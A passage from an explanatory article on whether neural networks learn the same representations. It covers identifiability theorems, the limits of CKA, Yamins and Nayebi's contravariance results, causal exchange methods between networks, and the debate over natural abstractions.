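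Identifiability theory asks when a model's predictions determine its internal variables, apart from some known class of changes. For the last hidden layer of many classifiers and language models, there is a simple answer. These models give each label or token $y$ a vector $g(y)$ and compute its probability from the inner product with the hidden representation $f(x)$, so that

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

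where $y_0$ is any fixed reference label. Suppose two models, A and B, have $d$ units in this layer and give identical probabilities. Choose $d$ other labels whose difference vectors $g(y) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent in both models, and stack these vectors as the rows of matrices $G_A$ and $G_B$. Then $G_A f_A(x) = G_B f_B(x)$, and therefore

$$f_A(x) = G_A^{-1} G_B\, f_B(x)$$

When two representations differ only by an invertible linear map, linear stitching can undo the map perfectly, but their CKA may still be well below 1.

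This result requires the predictions to be exactly equal. When they are only nearly equal, it can be impossible to recover one network's representation from the other's. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each have three labels and two hidden units. For every picture of a cat, A gives a probability of 0.001 to "dog" and 0.000001 to "truck". B does the same for half of the cats and swaps the two numbers for the other half. Both give "cat" the same probability, about 0.999, so their accuracy and loss on these pictures are identical. Their predictions differ by only 0.0035 nats on average, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ). But the hidden layer depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, so A represents all the cats by a single point and B by two points far apart. No function, linear or otherwise, could turn A's representation of cats into B's.

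### Minimal solutions to hard tasks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that hard tasks nevertheless force networks to be alike. The theory is named after Cao and Yamins's (2024) informal principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task will be more similar.

The first theorem applies when a linear map (with an added constant) can translate between two networks at each of two adjacent layers. Every unit that the task uses in the earlier layer must then match a single unit in the other network, up to a rescaling. This holds for ReLU units because each one bends the next layer's activations at the inputs where its own value crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a bend or move it to other inputs, so if the next layers are linearly related, their bends must coincide.

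Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a layer by the fewest units a network can use there to solve it. If a task requires at least 300 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 30% of the layer's units must have a match.

The second theorem, called zippering, assumes only linear agreement at the final layer. If neither network has redundant units, the agreement extends backward one layer at a time, down to individual units. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. The theorem is consistent with Braun and colleagues' results on linear networks, because a linear unit has no bend from which its direction could be identified.

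In their abstract, Yamins and Nayebi call convergent evolution between networks "probably inevitable", which is much stronger than their theorems support for real networks. They acknowledge that nobody has established how close trained networks or brains are to minimal, or whether training avoids the exceptional cases. The version of the theorem for approximate agreement also requires a close match at the last layer, because a small mismatch there can grow at every step backward. If the mismatch can double at each of ten steps, the bound guarantees that half the units in a 1,000-unit layer match with an accuracy of 0.9 only if the final mismatch is below about 0.002. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the growth factors for standard architectures.

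The restriction that matters most for the natural abstraction hypothesis is that both networks must have the same kind of unit. Their widths and depths may differ, but the theorems don't apply to a pair such as a ReLU network and the squaring network from the first section, which computed the same function as network A but lost the sign. The theorems also cover only two solutions to the same task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis is about networks trained on different tasks.

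Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the search for the right similarity measure is "a bit moot", since on hard tasks loose agreement implies strict agreement. Their own analysis makes an exception for CKA, which changes when a network holds extra copies of a unit. If a layer has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and another network has the same two units but ten copies of the first, their CKA is

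$$\frac{10 + 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{100 + 1}} \approx 0.77$$

Two layers can have a low linear CKA even when a linear map translates perfectly between them, so a low score is poor evidence that they disagree. A high score is useful evidence of agreement, because a linear CKA close to 1 provably guarantees a good linear match.

Yamins and Nayebi cite two results related to recoverability. The first is a theorem by Nayebi that two minimal systems which perform almost optimally on the same tasks must be linked by an invertible map. The second is an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which harder tasks made recurrent networks' dynamics more similar across random starts while their weights became more different. One would expect this if task difficulty constrains what a network computes more than how it stores its solution.

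### Exchanging part of a representation

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it can succeed with any activation that leads the receiver to the right answer. A stricter causal test replaces only the part thought to carry one variable, then checks whether the network behaves as if only that variable had changed.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method of this kind for a single network, called distributed alignment search. The experimenter proposes a simple algorithm for the task, with named variables, and keeps the network's weights frozen while training a rotation of its activations to collect each variable into a few coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how to score the result. The experimenter copies a variable's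 coordinates from one input's activation into another's and counts how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change.

*Model Alignment Search* extends this to two networks, with a separate rotation for each. If $h_A$ is the source network's activation and $h_B$ the target's, the new activation for the target is

$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big)$$

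Here $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the rotations and $D$ selects the coordinates to exchange. This form assumes layers of equal width. Suppose both networks count objects. The source has counted 5 and stores the count in its first unit. The target has counted 3 and stores the count and another quantity, currently 2, along two diagonal directions, so its activation is (0.71, 3.54). Replacing the target's count with the source's and leaving the other quantity unchanged gives (2.12, 4.95). If the target now behaves as it would for an input with five objects, the two networks share a usable representation of number.

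The experiments used small networks trained on a task much like this one. Each network read between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of response tokens. Exchanges between the input embeddings of GRUs (another gated recurrent design), LSTMs and transformers produced correct behavior more than 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that different architectures share information, though embeddings are the first and simplest stage of processing. Exchanges with GRUs trained on a version of the task that used the same token for objects and responses succeeded only 55.5% of the time.

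Deeper in the networks, two GRUs with different random starts could exchange their hidden states, but two transformers largely could not. The transformers' hidden states scored higher on CKA and RSA than this failure would suggest. The exchange probably failed because a transformer recounts the objects at every step by looking back at the earlier tokens, so changing its activation at one step doesn't change the count at the next. Both designs use the number of objects, but only the GRU stores it as a running total. A failed exchange can therefore mean that the experimenter looked for the variable in the wrong place.

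The method also revealed differences that stitching missed. Some GRUs had to round the count to a multiple of 3 or give its remainder after division by 4. Each had an identifiable number variable, but exchanges between GRUs trained on different tasks showed that they encoded it differently. Stitching made them look more alike. Between GRUs trained on the original task, stitching needed only two dimensions to work almost perfectly, while an exchange needed at least four.

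If every 0 is on a red background, an exchange alone may not distinguish a network that represents colors from one that represents digits. Moving the color network's "red" into the digit network could produce exactly the right behavior. The experimenter has to include sources in which the two conflict, such as a 0 on green. The color network would then supply the value that goes with 1, and the exchange would fail. Researchers therefore need some idea of which variables might be standing in for each other. Even a successful exchange doesn't prove that the target works this way in ordinary use, because the exchange can create activations unlike any that the target normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* deals with this problem.

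### The debate over natural abstractions

In one small test, an independent researcher applied several of these methods to six language models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, each with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts. For pairs from different families, the highest debiased CKA was between 0.18 and 0.22. None of 500 shuffles reached these values, so the agreement was real but weak. Two Llama models of different sizes reached 0.91, but that peak came from their first layers and probably reflects their shared tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Averaged over all layer pairs, the two Llama models scored 0.61 and the other pairs scored between 0.05 and 0.11.

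The researcher also fitted linear maps between models on general text and used them to transfer simple classifiers. A classifier for sports news was 97% accurate when transferred from the smaller Llama to the larger one, compared with 98.6% for one trained directly on the larger model. The accuracy was 71% from Gemma to Qwen, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier for toxic text reached 64%, and one for telling positive reviews from negative ones did no better than guessing.

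At least some of these failures probably come from the maps and not from the models, which weakens the researcher's view that the results challenge the idea that models converge, at least at this size. More relevant training data should have helped if the fitting had worked, but accuracy fell to 50% when the map from Gemma to Qwen was trained on the news task itself. The contrast between families also provides little evidence about architecture, because all six models are transformers that differ mainly in data, tokenizer and details of design.

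Other objections concern what networks converge on rather than whether they converge. One critic argues that networks trained on photographs and human text learn the statistics of the world at a human scale, as people have chosen to record it. Combining more datasets wouldn't remove this limit, because people also designed the satellites and medical scanners and decided where to point them. The critic adds that the best examples of convergence are low-level features such as edge detectors, which are close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of an image. There is less evidence that networks converge on concepts like "dog" or "tree", and researchers may notice features that match across networks more readily than ones that don't. On this view, the theorems about natural latents are sound, but nobody has shown that the important variables in the world generally meet the theorems'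 conditions.

Defenders reply that narrow datasets are the wrong test, and that differences should shrink as networks learn from broader data. One commenter on the critic's argument reported results from models trained on which items occur close together in time. Shuffling the order of the data removed 95% of the signal, which suggests that the models had learned real sequential structure, but doesn't show that a different learner would extract the same concepts from the same data.

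The same commenter reported that a model which could memorize its training text formed no concepts that transferred to new text, while the same architecture formed them when the text was too large to memorize. These results are unpublished, but they fit the theory. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in systems with limited capacity, Braun and colleagues get a unique geometry only from the most economical solutions, and Yamins and Nayebi's strongest theorem requires minimal networks. A test of the hypothesis should therefore vary the pressure on the networks to compress, as well as their data and architecture.

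The importance of the critic's main objection depends on the purpose of the hypothesis. If the claim is that any intelligence would find the same concepts, shared human data is a serious confound, and the existing scores can't rule it out. The objection matters less if the aim is to find human concepts inside AI systems, because those systems may share our concepts precisely because they were trained on human records. In that case, though, the agreement could weaken as systems learn more from other sources, such as simulations or their own experiments, and we couldn't predict this from high scores between today's models.
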